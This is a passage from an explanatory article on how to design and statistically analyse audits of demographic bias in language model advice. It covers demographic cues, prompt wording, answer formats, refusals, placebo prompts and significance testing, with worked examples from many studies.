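A label changes one or two words, so researchers can attribute any gap to those words with some confidence. But few people state their race when asking about weight loss. Chat histories are realistic, but they also differ in topic, length and tone, any of which could explain a gap. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using several realistic cues, reporting each result separately and checking what else each cue changes.

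The best cue also depends on the product. Names suit a chatbot that has the user's name on file, as in the study by Eloundou and colleagues. Labels are more realistic for an assistant that stores facts about its users, or for questions in which people mention their gender because they think it is relevant.

Short answers also limit what most of these experiments can show. "Yes, go today" and "Yes, if it gets worse" would both count as a yes, although a patient might act on them differently. In the study by Weeber and colleagues, the only task with open-ended answers was writing about political issues. Groups differed significantly in 3 of that task's 18 combinations of cue and attribute, compared with 10 of 18 for yes-or-no medical advice. The tasks differ in subject as well as format, so this comparison does not establish that open-ended advice is fairer. It also does not test whether names,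 labels and chat histories would lead to different conclusions about a full page of career advice.

### Cues for a role the model plays

The choice of cue also matters when researchers tell a model to play a person rather than advise one. Lutz and colleagues had five open models write self-descriptions and answer survey questions as people of different ethnic groups and genders. They signalled the group with a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a description ("a Hispanic woman"), or a description that names the category ("a person of gender 'female'").

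Surnames led to fewer stereotyped words than descriptions did in all five models. The most extreme difference was in language. When the researchers asked OLMo-2 32B in English to think of a Hispanic person, it wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions mainly in another language, compared with 0.5% when they used a Hispanic surname. Surnames did little to bring the survey answers closer to those of real people. Putting the description into a mock interview helped more.

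Here, too, a name could signal something other than the intended group. The researchers used surnames common among Black Americans, but the models sometimes placed the person in France. One described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris.

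## Wording, answer format and scenario design as sources of apparent bias

Even with a well-chosen cue, the rest of the prompt can create, hide or reverse a gap between groups. Other differences in wording between paired prompts can produce a gap by themselves. Although wording shared by both prompts can't, it can change the gap's size, so an audit that uses one template may find a gap that disappears under another template with the same meaning.

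### Paraphrases

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) showed that rewording a bias test can change its result. They tested RoBERTa, a language model much smaller and older than those behind today's chatbots. They took seven templates from an existing test of gender bias in sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, and reworded them. For example, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation".

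Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about gender. A statistically significant gap disappeared in nine cases, a new one appeared in three, and the direction reversed in one. Some of the nine gaps may have barely changed, since a small drop can make a result insignificant. Other changes were large. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, switching from active to passive voice changed the gap between women and men from −11.4 to +17.5 percentage points.

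Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers also have to separate the effect of rewording from this random variation. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five wordings of each question. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the combinations of model and stereotype. Five wordings give an answer more chances to change than a few repeated calls do, so the researchers also compared three answers in each condition. With the temperature set to 0, answers still changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings and in 6.3% across three identical calls. Rewording therefore added only about 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 7.5).

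Even so, the choice of question moved each model's overall rate of agreement with stereotypes by 5 to 14 points. The best control is to spread the prompts over many templates, which need not require more responses. Gan and colleagues simulated audits with 200 responses per model and compared the results with the average over 360 templates. Audits that used a single template missed that average by 10.6 points, while audits that drew their prompts at random from all the templates missed it by 1.9. The templates also differed in task, tone and assigned role, so the improvement is not due to wording alone.

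Some demographic gaps persist when the prompt is reworded. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their yes-or-no decision questions as formal bulleted lists, lists of pros and cons, emotional pleas and sloppy messages full of typos. The direction of the demographic differences stayed the same in every style, but the emotional version generally produced larger differences and the formal list smaller ones.

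### Who asks, and how much they say

In their 2024 audit, Geiger and colleagues asked four versions of ChatGPT what the opening salary offer should be for a recent graduate joining Google. They wrote half of the prompts as the graduate and half as the hiring manager. The table shows average differences for the two newest versions.

| Model | Graduate asking minus manager asking | "He" minus "she", graduate asking | "He" minus "she", manager asking |
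| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $22,907 | $1,324 | $132 |
| GPT-4o | $22,357 | $809 | −$551 |

Employees usually open with high figures and employers with low ones, so the large difference in the first column is reasonable. It would still badly distort a comparison between men and women if more of the men's questions came from employees. The gender gaps also depended on who asked. Both were significant when the graduate asked, but neither passed the researchers' strict threshold when the manager did.

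However, the gender cue changed along with the voice. The graduate wrote "My pronouns are she/her", while the manager wrote "She has a bachelor's degree". In slides about the study, Geiger and colleagues say they suspect that ChatGPT replaced gendered pronouns in ordinary sentences before the model processed them, but did not change pronoun-sharing sentences. If so, the manager's prompts may have reached the model without a gender cue. A cleaner test would use the same kind of cue in both voices.

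The amount of detail in the prompt can matter even more. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 how much a user should offer for a bicycle, and varied the seller's name. One version of the prompt gave no information about the bicycle, another gave its make, model and year, and a third added a resale value of $500 from a price guide. Without details, GPT-4 suggested much lower offers to sellers with typically Black names than to sellers with typically White names, and lower offers to women than to men. With the resale value, the offers were virtually identical.

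Details without a number reduced the gaps for bicycles and cars, but for a house they introduced a racial gap and reversed the gender gap. The description of the house gave the model a new way to use the name, and in some answers it explicitly assumed that the White seller lived in a neighbourhood with a higher price per square foot.

A numerical anchor probably leaves the model's associations unchanged and only makes them irrelevant to the answer. An audit whose prompts all include a figure could therefore miss a gap that affects users who don't provide a figure, while an audit of prompts without figures could exaggerate the gap for users who do. Auditors should test both kinds of prompt and choose the anchor carefully. In the hiring prompts of Salinas and colleagues, the anchor was the applicant's previous salary, which could pass on an earlier employer's underpayment even if the model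 treated everyone with the same salary history alike.

The sparse negotiation prompts of Born and colleagues produced gaps of thousands of dollars, while GPT-5.2's racial gaps stayed below 2% in the more detailed job offers of Tonneau and colleagues. The level of detail may help explain this difference, but the two studies also used different models and cues and compared different groups.

### Judging people separately or side by side

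In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether bias looks different when a model considers one person at a time. In their toy example, a school needs a maths teacher. In the separate format, the model is asked "Should the school hire Mary?" in one prompt and the same question about James in another. In the side-by-side format, it is asked which of the two the school should hire. Neither format includes information that would justify a preference.

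Gender gaps were larger when the man and the woman appeared side by side than when they appeared separately, for almost every combination of model and benchmark. In one set of scenarios, where the person chosen would benefit, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gap in the separate format. Side by side, its gap was 0.77 in favour of women, meaning it chose the woman about 88% of the time. The size of the gap varied widely between models, and two of the ten had gaps of only 0.03 and 0.04 in these scenarios.

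Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that comparing candidates side by side exposes hidden discrimination. But a forced choice can also turn a tiny preference into a very large gap. Suppose a model in effect scores Mary at 81 and James at 80, and recommends anyone above 60. It will recommend both when it assesses them separately, but will choose Mary every time it compares them directly. The side-by-side format therefore makes her one-point advantage look enormous, although the separate format would miss it. When the prompt contained enough information to determine the right answer, the two formats no longer differed significantly.

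The separate format is more realistic for most advice, because users usually ask about their own situation rather than a choice between a man and a woman. Liu and colleagues put both people in one prompt in their value dilemmas, so the tilt they found towards women's proposals might be weaker in advice to a single user.

A neutral option such as "prefer not to answer" can also hide a preference. Suppose a model gives the neutral answer in 90 of 100 cases, chooses the woman in 9 and the man in 1. The overall gap is only 8 percentage points, although the model chose the woman in nine of its ten definite answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues found this kind of pattern. Neutral options made definite choices rarer, but the remaining choices were still heavily skewed. Reporting both the overall gap and the split among definite choices solves the problem.

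### Option order and answer format

Side-by-side questions add another confound, because many models favour an option for its position in the list. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme example in tests of decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In one quiz with four nearly identical options, GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, chose the first option 97% of the time, and a competing model, Jev-1.14, did so 51% of the time. Position probably matters less when the options really differ, but a model that favours the first option would seem to favour men in any test that always listed the man first.

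Averaging over both orders, as Marcuzzi and colleagues did, removes the false gap, but it doesn't make the model's choices depend any less on position. If a model chooses the first option 97% of the time regardless of who is listed there, each gender will be chosen close to 50% of the time on average, and the test could hardly detect any gender preference the model had. It is therefore useful to report how often the model chooses the same person after the order changes.

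The answer format can also change which model looks more biased. Gan and colleagues put the same 200 stereotypes into four common test formats and compared every pair of their eight models. In 9 of the 28 pairs, the model that looked less biased in one format looked more biased in another.

Asking a model to explain its choice can also change the choice. When Gan and colleagues required both a choice and an explanation, the choices matched those from the original format in only 61.2% of the cases they could compare. The choice and the explanation diverged in 34.2% of responses, usually because the model picked the stereotyped option but its explanation did not endorse the stereotype. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because some formats asked for something other than the model's opinion. But an audit that scores choices and one that scores explanations could reach different conclusions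 from the same responses.

### Refusals

Researchers often leave refusals out of the analysis, which is safe only if refusals are rare or unrelated to what the model would have answered. In another part of their study, Wongso and colleagues had models rate the average intelligence of the residents of real places from 0.0 to 9.9. They asked this objectionable question only to measure bias, and counted any systematic link between the ratings and local living conditions as a sign of bias.

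When the prompt used the original wording and identified places only by their coordinates, GPT-6 Luna refused to rate 10% of 500 places. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that 0.0 meant the highest intelligence, it refused to rate 61%. Among the places it rated, the correlation between its ratings and infant mortality hardly changed (from −0.48 to −0.49). When the prompt used place names instead of coordinates, reversing the scale raised refusals from 12% to 36% and weakened the correlation from −0.62 to −0.01. The bias may have disappeared in that version, but the model may also have refused to rate the places that had produced it, or misread the reversed scale.

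Refusals can also enter the bias score directly. The score in this study was

$$B=\rho\times\text{MAD}\times\alpha^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with infant mortality, MAD is how far the ratings typically lie from their average, and $\alpha$ is the share of questions answered. For GPT-6 Luna with coordinates, the published values give about $-0.48\times0.10\times0.90^2=-0.039$ under the original wording and $-0.49\times0.14\times0.39^2=-0.010$ under the reversed scale. The score shrank by roughly three quarters, even though the remaining ratings varied more and were just as closely tied to infant mortality. The whole improvement came from refusals.

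An audit of advice should count a refusal as an outcome and compare refusal rates between groups before comparing the answers. A model that refused to name a salary for women more often than for men would be treating them differently, even if the salaries it named were identical.

### Added text and placebo prompts

An audit that compares prompts with and without the line "User is a woman" varies both the demographic attribute and the presence of an extra sentence. A placebo prompt separates the two effects by adding a sentence of similar length with no demographic content, such as "User prefers contact by email". If the placebo changes the advice as much as the demographic sentence does, the attribute probably contributed little to the change.

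In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) used this design to study an instruction instead of a cue. They gave 47 models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions in four versions that differed only in the final sentence.

| Version | Example of the added sentence's content |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | None |
| Nonsense | Avoid "aerodynamic shortcuts that don't generalize" |
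| Neutral | Use evidence-based reasoning and avoid common diagnostic errors |
| Equity | Account for disparities affecting minorities |

The researchers counted how often answers mentioned a demographic attribute, such as race or social class, that the question had not. This happened in 0.7% of baseline answers and 33.1% of answers after the equity sentence. The rate stayed at 0.7% after the nonsense sentence, so adding an extra instruction did not in itself cause the increase. The neutral sentence is a stricter control because it is relevant to medicine as well as similar in length. The typical model still mentioned demographics 18 times as often after the equity sentence as after the neutral one. Different phrasings of the equity instruction produced rates from 14% to 56%.

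Mardian and Liu describe this as models inventing patient demographics, but 91% of the additions were general statements about populations. Only 0.71% of the answers after an equity sentence assigned the patient a demographic attribute. Much of the increase may be compliance, since the instruction asked about disparities. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed a thyroid condition correctly in the three other versions, but after the equity sentence it considered rates among Black and Hispanic women and chose the wrong diagnosis. Overall accuracy fell from 72.8% to 72.0%.

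In the salary audit by Geiger and colleagues, when the graduate asked GPT-4 Turbo, the salary figure was $326 higher with "she/her" than with no pronoun sentence, $1,650 higher with "he/him" and $2,811 higher with "they/them". Sharing any pronouns may account for part of these increases, which a placebo sentence could have tested. The comparison between "he/him" and "she/her" avoids this problem because both prompts contain a pronoun sentence.

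### Demographic prefixes without a placebo

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions, first as written and then with each of six prefixes, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The answer differed from the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The study had no placebo, which makes this result much harder to interpret.

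Race and sex are only one possible cause of the changed answers. The original questions had no prefix, so any effect of adding one counts as a demographic change. The researchers also ran the models at temperature 0.7, which makes answers vary from run to run. They ran each original question ten times, enough to estimate how much the answers vary by chance, but did not report an estimate.

Many of the prefixes also made no sense. The code kept the patient's age if the question opened with a description in a format it could parse, and otherwise wrote "45-year-old". One resulting prompt introduced a 45-year-old white man and then, in the same sentence, a 25-year-old woman with double vision. Four of the six prefixes changed MedGemma 27B's answer to this question, but the garbled patient description may have caused the changes. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their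 method a stress test rather than a clean causal test.

Their published rates for individual models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%, which looks worse than the overall figure. These rates appear to count every question on which at least one of the six prefixes changed the answer. As with the five wordings in the study by Gan and colleagues, testing more versions gives an answer more chances to change.

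The study therefore shows that answers often changed when a prefix was added, but not how many of the changes came from race or sex. Comparing the "Black male" and "White male" versions of each question would be much more informative, because both contain the same extra words and misplaced age. Running each version several times would also make it possible to separate a racial difference from noise.

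### Instructions about gender and fairness

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a system prompt alone can change a model's advice. They had Llama 3.3 70B write career plans for fictional students whose biographies differed only in name and pronouns. One system prompt told the model to base its suggestions on the student's experience and skills. The other directed it towards stereotypically male occupations for men and stereotypically female ones for women.

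A separate classifier then measured agency, the share of sentences that described the student as independent, ambitious or successful.

| System prompt | Agency, men | Agency, women | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| Biased | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |

The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference between the two gaps is a prompt effect. Almost all of that difference came from weaker descriptions of women. The effect also depended on training, because the model could follow the biased instruction only if it had already learned which jobs and traits people associate with each gender.

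The neutral prompt still told the model to rely on experience and skills, so the small gap of 0.019 does not show what Llama would write without instructions. A third condition with no system prompt would have shown this.

The bias also carried over into people's own writing. Hossain and colleagues had 123 university students write career plans with the biased assistant, with the neutral one or without AI. The gap in agency was 0.242 with the biased assistant, 0.032 with the neutral one and 0.117 without AI, although each group had only about 40 students.

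Instructions can also reduce a gap. Tamkin and colleagues told Claude 2.0 that considering protected characteristics was illegal, or asked it to decide as if it had never seen them. These instructions cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, equivalent to the chance of a yes rising from 50% to 54%. The decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

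Removing a gap with an instruction doesn't show where the gap came from. The tendency may remain in the weights and return when a developer deletes the instruction. In the same study, the discrimination score varied about as much between writing styles as between these instructions. If a model looks fairer after an instruction, evaluators should therefore repeat the test in several styles. They should test a claim about a product with its actual system prompt, while a claim about the model also needs a test without one.

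### Implausible scenarios

Filling templates automatically can produce combinations that make no sense, such as "a 90-year-old child". Tamkin and colleagues had a language model write 96 templates and removed 26 by hand, including any about children or students, which could have produced such combinations. Human raters judged a sample of the completed questions and gave 98% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for being well written and sensible.

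The researchers filled every template with ages from 20 to 100, so the job applicant with a few years of experience as an accountant was 100 years old in some versions. If that applicant scored lower, the strange career history may have been a cause as well as age. This problem affects one of the study's main findings, that people over 60 received lower scores. Age ranges that suit each scenario would avoid it.

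Auditors can't rely on a model to point out a scenario that makes no sense, so someone has to read the completed prompts. Geiger and colleagues included graduates of Hogwarts, the school in Harry Potter, and of real diploma mills that authorities had shut down, along with a nonsense degree subject called "Xyzzy". For the fictional and fraudulent universities, some versions of ChatGPT lowered the salary by only about 5 to 10% and still gave a plausible figure.

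The table lists the main confounds outside the cue, with a typical symptom and control for each.

| Confound | Symptom | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | The gap changes size or direction when the wording changes | Many templates, plus repeated identical prompts |
| Voice | The gap depends on who asks | Same voice and same kind of cue on both sides |
| Level of detail | The gap disappears once the prompt includes a figure | Test with and without the figure |
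| Side-by-side comparison | A large gap in direct choices, almost none in separate answers | The format that users would meet, or both |
| Option order | The choice follows the position, not the person | Both orders, plus the share of choices that stay with the person |
| Refusals and neutral answers | Little measured bias, but few definite answers | Compare refusal rates, then the remaining choices |
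| Added text | Any extra sentence changes the answer | Placebo prompt of similar length |
| Instructions | The gap changes with the system prompt | Test with the product's prompt and with none |
| Implausible pairing | Changes cluster in contradictory or odd cases | Read the completed prompts and remove or repair bad ones |

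## Testing whether a difference is larger than chance

Even when two prompts differ only in the demographic cue, the difference between the model's answers can be due to chance. Answers vary from run to run, and a different set of scenarios might have produced a larger or smaller difference.

Suppose an audit has 40 scenarios, each about a different job offer. The researchers send each scenario 50 times with a male user and 50 times with a female user, which gives 4,000 answers. The model advises men to take the job 62% of the time and women 58% of the time.

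One way to test the 4-point gap is to treat all 4,000 answers as independent. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{2000}+\frac{0.58\times0.42}{2000}}=1.55\text{ points}.$$

Another way is to calculate the gap in each scenario and treat the 40 gaps as the data. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 20 points, because the model favours men in some scenarios and women in others. The standard error of the mean gap is then $20/\sqrt{40}=3.16$ points.

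| | 4,000 answers | 40 scenario differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error | 1.55 points | 3.16 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | z = 2.6 | t = 1.3 |
| p-value | about 0.01 | about 0.2 |
| Question answered | Would these 40 scenarios show a gap again? | Would other scenarios of this kind show a gap on average? |

The second analysis gives a much weaker result because the 50 answers to one scenario share its city, salary and employer. If something peculiar to an offer in Seattle makes the model favour men, another 50 runs of that scenario will repeat the effect without showing whether it occurs with other offers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns psychologists against the same mistake of counting repeated answers as if each came from a different participant, which inflates the sample size.

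The narrower question is sometimes the right one. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tests each combination of model, scenario and language separately. Such a test can show that demographic framing changes a model's response to one emergency, which matters if that emergency is common. But most claims about career advice are about job offers in general, so they need the second analysis.

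### More runs or more scenarios

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from rerunning a question from the noise that comes from which questions the researchers sampled. For $N$ scenarios with $K$ runs per version,

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{scenarios}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right).$$

More runs shrink only the second term. In the example, variation between runs accounts for at most 96 of the 400 squared points of variance between scenario differences. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be at least about 2.8 points, and a 4-point gap would still not be significant. Spreading the same 4,000 prompts over 200 scenarios, with 10 runs per version, would lower the standard error to about 2 points.

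But in paired comparisons of models on standard benchmarks, Wang found that the noise from rerunning usually exceeded the noise from sampling questions, so averaging over several runs helped a lot. A small pilot study can show which kind of noise is larger in an audit.

A reanalysis of the mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. The benchmark has 100 school problems and 50 variants of each, with different names and numbers. Its creators reported that 25 models did worse on the variants and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and treated the variants of each problem as related. Performance changed significantly for only eight models, and for four of them the change was no longer significant after accounting for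 the larger numbers in the variants.

### Current guidance on error bars

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every score. When two models answer the same questions, he recommends analysing the difference on each question, and when questions come in related groups, he recommends clustered standard errors. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

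In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published more detailed guidance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out a statistical model for evaluations. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. For a fixed set, the usual formula overstates the uncertainty because it counts stable differences between questions as noise. The same applies to the 1.55 points in the example.

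In a separate draft, NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs paired and clustered comparisons and corrects for multiple tests.

### Matching the test to the outcome

The right test depends on what the model produces and on how the researchers collected the answers.

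| Outcome | Suitable test |
| --- | --- |
| One yes-or-no answer per version | McNemar's test |
| Share of yes answers over many runs | Permutation test or paired t-test on the scenario differences |
| Salary or other number | Paired t-test, or Wilcoxon signed-rank test if a few gaps are extreme |
| Many scenarios crossed with many names | Mixed-effects model |
| Any of these, when a formula for the error is doubtful | Bootstrap by scenario |

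McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the answer changed. Suppose a model answers 200 scenarios twice, once for a man and once for a woman. It gives both users the same answer in 190 scenarios, and in the other 10 it says yes to the man and no to the woman. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 10 would go the same way by chance about 0.2% of the time.

A plain chi-squared test would miss this because it compares the overall number of yes answers and ignores the pairing. If men got 110 yes answers and women 100, it would give a p-value of 0.32. With repeated runs, the test can err in the opposite direction. For the 4,000 answers above, it gives a p-value of about 0.01, which greatly overstates the evidence about job offers in general.

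For shares or average salaries, a sign-flip permutation test needs few assumptions:

1. For each scenario, subtract the women's average from the men's.
2. Average these differences over all scenarios. In the example, the result is 4 points.
3. For each scenario, toss a coin and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands heads. This is equivalent to swapping the labels "man" and "woman" on all the answers to that scenario.
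4. Average the differences again and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, say, 10,000 times.
6. Count how often the recorded average is at least 4 points in either direction. Add 1 to this count and divide by 10,001 to get the p-value.

If gender makes no difference, each scenario's gap is as likely to favour men as women, so the reversed versions show what chance could produce. All the answers to a scenario must change sign together, because shuffling the 4,000 answers individually would repeat the original mistake. Liu and colleagues likewise treated each value dilemma as one unit in their permutation test.

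First names add another source of variation, because an audit with five male and five female names has sampled only a few of the names that real users have. A mixed-effects model can handle both:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{man}+u_s+v_s\,\text{man}+w_n.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a yes and $\beta_1$ is the average effect of gender. The term $u_s$ accounts for some scenarios getting more yes answers than others, $v_s$ for the gender gap differing between scenarios, and $w_n$ for differences between individual names. Researchers sometimes leave out $v_s$. The gap is then treated as the same in every scenario, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

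The bootstrap avoids much of this modelling. Researchers draw 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap using all the answers to each scenario drawn. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting gaps form a 95% confidence interval.

All these paired methods require researchers to record which answers belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning and tool use, kept individual results but did not link them across conditions, so it could not include McNemar's test or a paired permutation test.

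Unbalanced scenarios can also create a gap. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the name-swapping replication mentioned earlier, included an extra test of rewording in which Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The test schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, and the gap fell to 0.01 points when the researchers compared scores for the same applications.

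### The noise floor at temperature zero

Answers can change between identical calls even at temperature 0, as Gan and colleagues saw, and *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that this variation can change the ranking of models. Researchers who set the temperature to 0 therefore can't assume, as they often do, that any change comes from the cue.

A low temperature can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of answering yes to a man and a 49% chance for a woman. At temperature 0, it would say yes to every man and no to every woman, so a 2-point difference would look like complete discrimination. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. If the answer is a single word, researchers can often read its probability directly instead.

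At ordinary sampling temperatures, a model's answers to two users can differ very often by chance alone. If the model answers yes 60% of the time to both users, and we sample one answer for each, the two answers will differ in $2\times0.6\times0.4=48\%$ of pairs, even though the cue has no effect.

The best check is to run the whole analysis on two batches of identical prompts. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of how fine-tuning changes behaviour. Across 40 models and settings, two batches from the same model typically differed by about 3 points on one set of questions. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the 5% a sound test should produce by chance. An audit could likewise compare two batches of the same men's prompts. If far more than 5% of these comparisons came out significant,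 the test would be too lenient.

### Many comparisons

A study that runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if no real differences exist. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant.

Holm's method protects against any false positive as well as the Bonferroni correction does, but misses fewer real effects. Researchers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Suppose four tests give 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The Bonferroni correction compares each with 0.0125, so only the first passes. With Holm's method, the second also passes because its threshold is 0.0167, but the third fails against 0.025.

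Either correction works only if researchers count all the tests they ran. Trying another wording or model takes little effort, so they can run dozens of analyses and report only the few that look interesting. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends specifying in advance which tests belong together and disclosing even abandoned prompts.

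Preregistration means publishing such a plan before collecting the data. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main comparisons beforehand and reported their later experiments separately. Readers can treat the later results more cautiously, since the researchers had already seen the first ones.

### Significant but tiny, or not significant but uncertain

With very large samples, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Suppose salary advice has a standard deviation of $20,000 and researchers collect a million independent answers for each gender. The standard error of the gap is about $28, so a gap of $60 would be significant, although no applicant would notice it. Born and colleagues sent 20,000 queries to each model, so the size of their salary gaps matters more than the p-values.

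Small samples have the opposite weakness. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tested whether models would invent different pain scores for Black and White patients. Four models gave 18 to 46 usable pairs each, and none showed a significant difference. The researchers rightly don't treat this as evidence that no disparity exists, since samples that small could easily miss a real one.

Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether the gap is too small to matter. They choose a margin, such as 3 percentage points, then test separately whether they can rule out a gap above +3 and a gap below −3. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and +3.

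In the example with 40 scenarios, the 90% interval runs from about −1.3 to +9.3 points. This range includes zero, so the audit has not established a gap, but the range also includes gaps large enough to matter. By Kaplan's rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors, which is nearly 9 points here. An 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap would require about 200 scenarios with 50 runs per version.

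The margin largely determines the answer, so it should reflect what would matter to a user. Vohra and Ravikiran took theirs from disparities in an earlier study of charitable aid. The table shows their comparison of Black and White job applicants, where positive gaps favour Black applicants.

| Task | Gap | Margin | Largest gap the data allow | Equivalent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | 0.090 | 0.084 | Yes |
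| Ranking, 150 sets of applicants | +0.03 positions | 0.067 | 0.174 | Undecided |
| Ranking, 750 sets of applicants | +0.008 positions | 0.067 | 0.052 | Yes |

The rating gap was significant before correction, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092, but small enough for the ratings to count as equivalent. These results do not conflict, because a gap can be real and still be negligible. The ranking result became conclusive only after the researchers saw the first estimate and decided to add 600 sets. For loans and triage, their ranking data could neither detect nor rule out a penalty of the published size.

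They also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to see whether the analysis would find them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the method could not reliably detect gaps that small.

### The same answers at three levels

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, show how far a conclusion can depend on the level of analysis. They collected 434 questions about education, jobs, investment and health from online forums, prepared a male and a female version of each, and sent them to four models. They wanted to know whether men and women received equally informative answers. One of their measures was Shannon entropy,

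$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of the text made up of word $x$. An answer with a more varied vocabulary has higher entropy. Two other measures also captured the richness of the vocabulary, so none of the three directly measured whether the advice was good.

| Level | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category | One answer per version, averaged over questions | 1 of 48 tests significant |
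| Question | 50 answers per version, each question tested separately | 1.1% to 38.2% of questions significant |
| Pair of answers | GPT-4o chose the more informative answer | A winner in 93% to 100% of pairs |

At the category level, chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 48 tests. But this is weak evidence of equality, because the researchers used a t-test for unrelated groups even though every male version had a matching female version. The questions ranged from 5 to 793 words, and a paired test would have removed much of the variation caused by these differences in length.

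The question-level tests can detect differences that cancel out in an average. About 5% of questions should pass by chance, and GPT-4 Turbo's rates were close to that, at 1.1% to 8.5%. Llama 3 stood out on health, where 30% to 38% of questions passed, depending on the measure. This is far above the chance rate and suggests the gendered wording affected many individual answers. In one published example, Llama 3 answered the man's question and refused the woman's, so refusals may account for part of the difference.

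Prabhune and colleagues conclude that most questions produced substantial differences. That conclusion depends on GPT-4o's verdicts, since their statistical tests found significant differences in only a minority of questions. A judge that almost always picks a winner would probably also pick one between two answers to the same prompt. Comparing pairs of answers to the male version of each question would have shown how often that happens.

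### When another model scores the text

GPT-4o, the judge, chose the man's answer more often in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and category, but the published procedure always showed it the man's answer first, so position bias may account for part of this result. Position bias cannot explain all the results, because GPT-4o chose the woman's answer more often for GPT-4 Turbo's education advice. The researchers hid the labels "male" and "female" from the judge, but phrases such as "college for girls" in some answers revealed the user's gender.

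The statistical test also overstated the significance of some results. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which treats men's wins and women's wins as independent, even though a win for one is a loss for the other. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's education advice, the percentages correspond to about 45 wins for men and 32 for women. The published p-value is 0.05, but a sign test on the same wins gives about 0.17. Llama 3's health answers, with about 72 wins to 16, would be highly significant under either test.

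Even without such problems, model judges are inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. At temperature 0, the figure was 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. When the judges scored answers separately from 1 to 10, 44.7% of the variation in scores was noise from repeated scoring.

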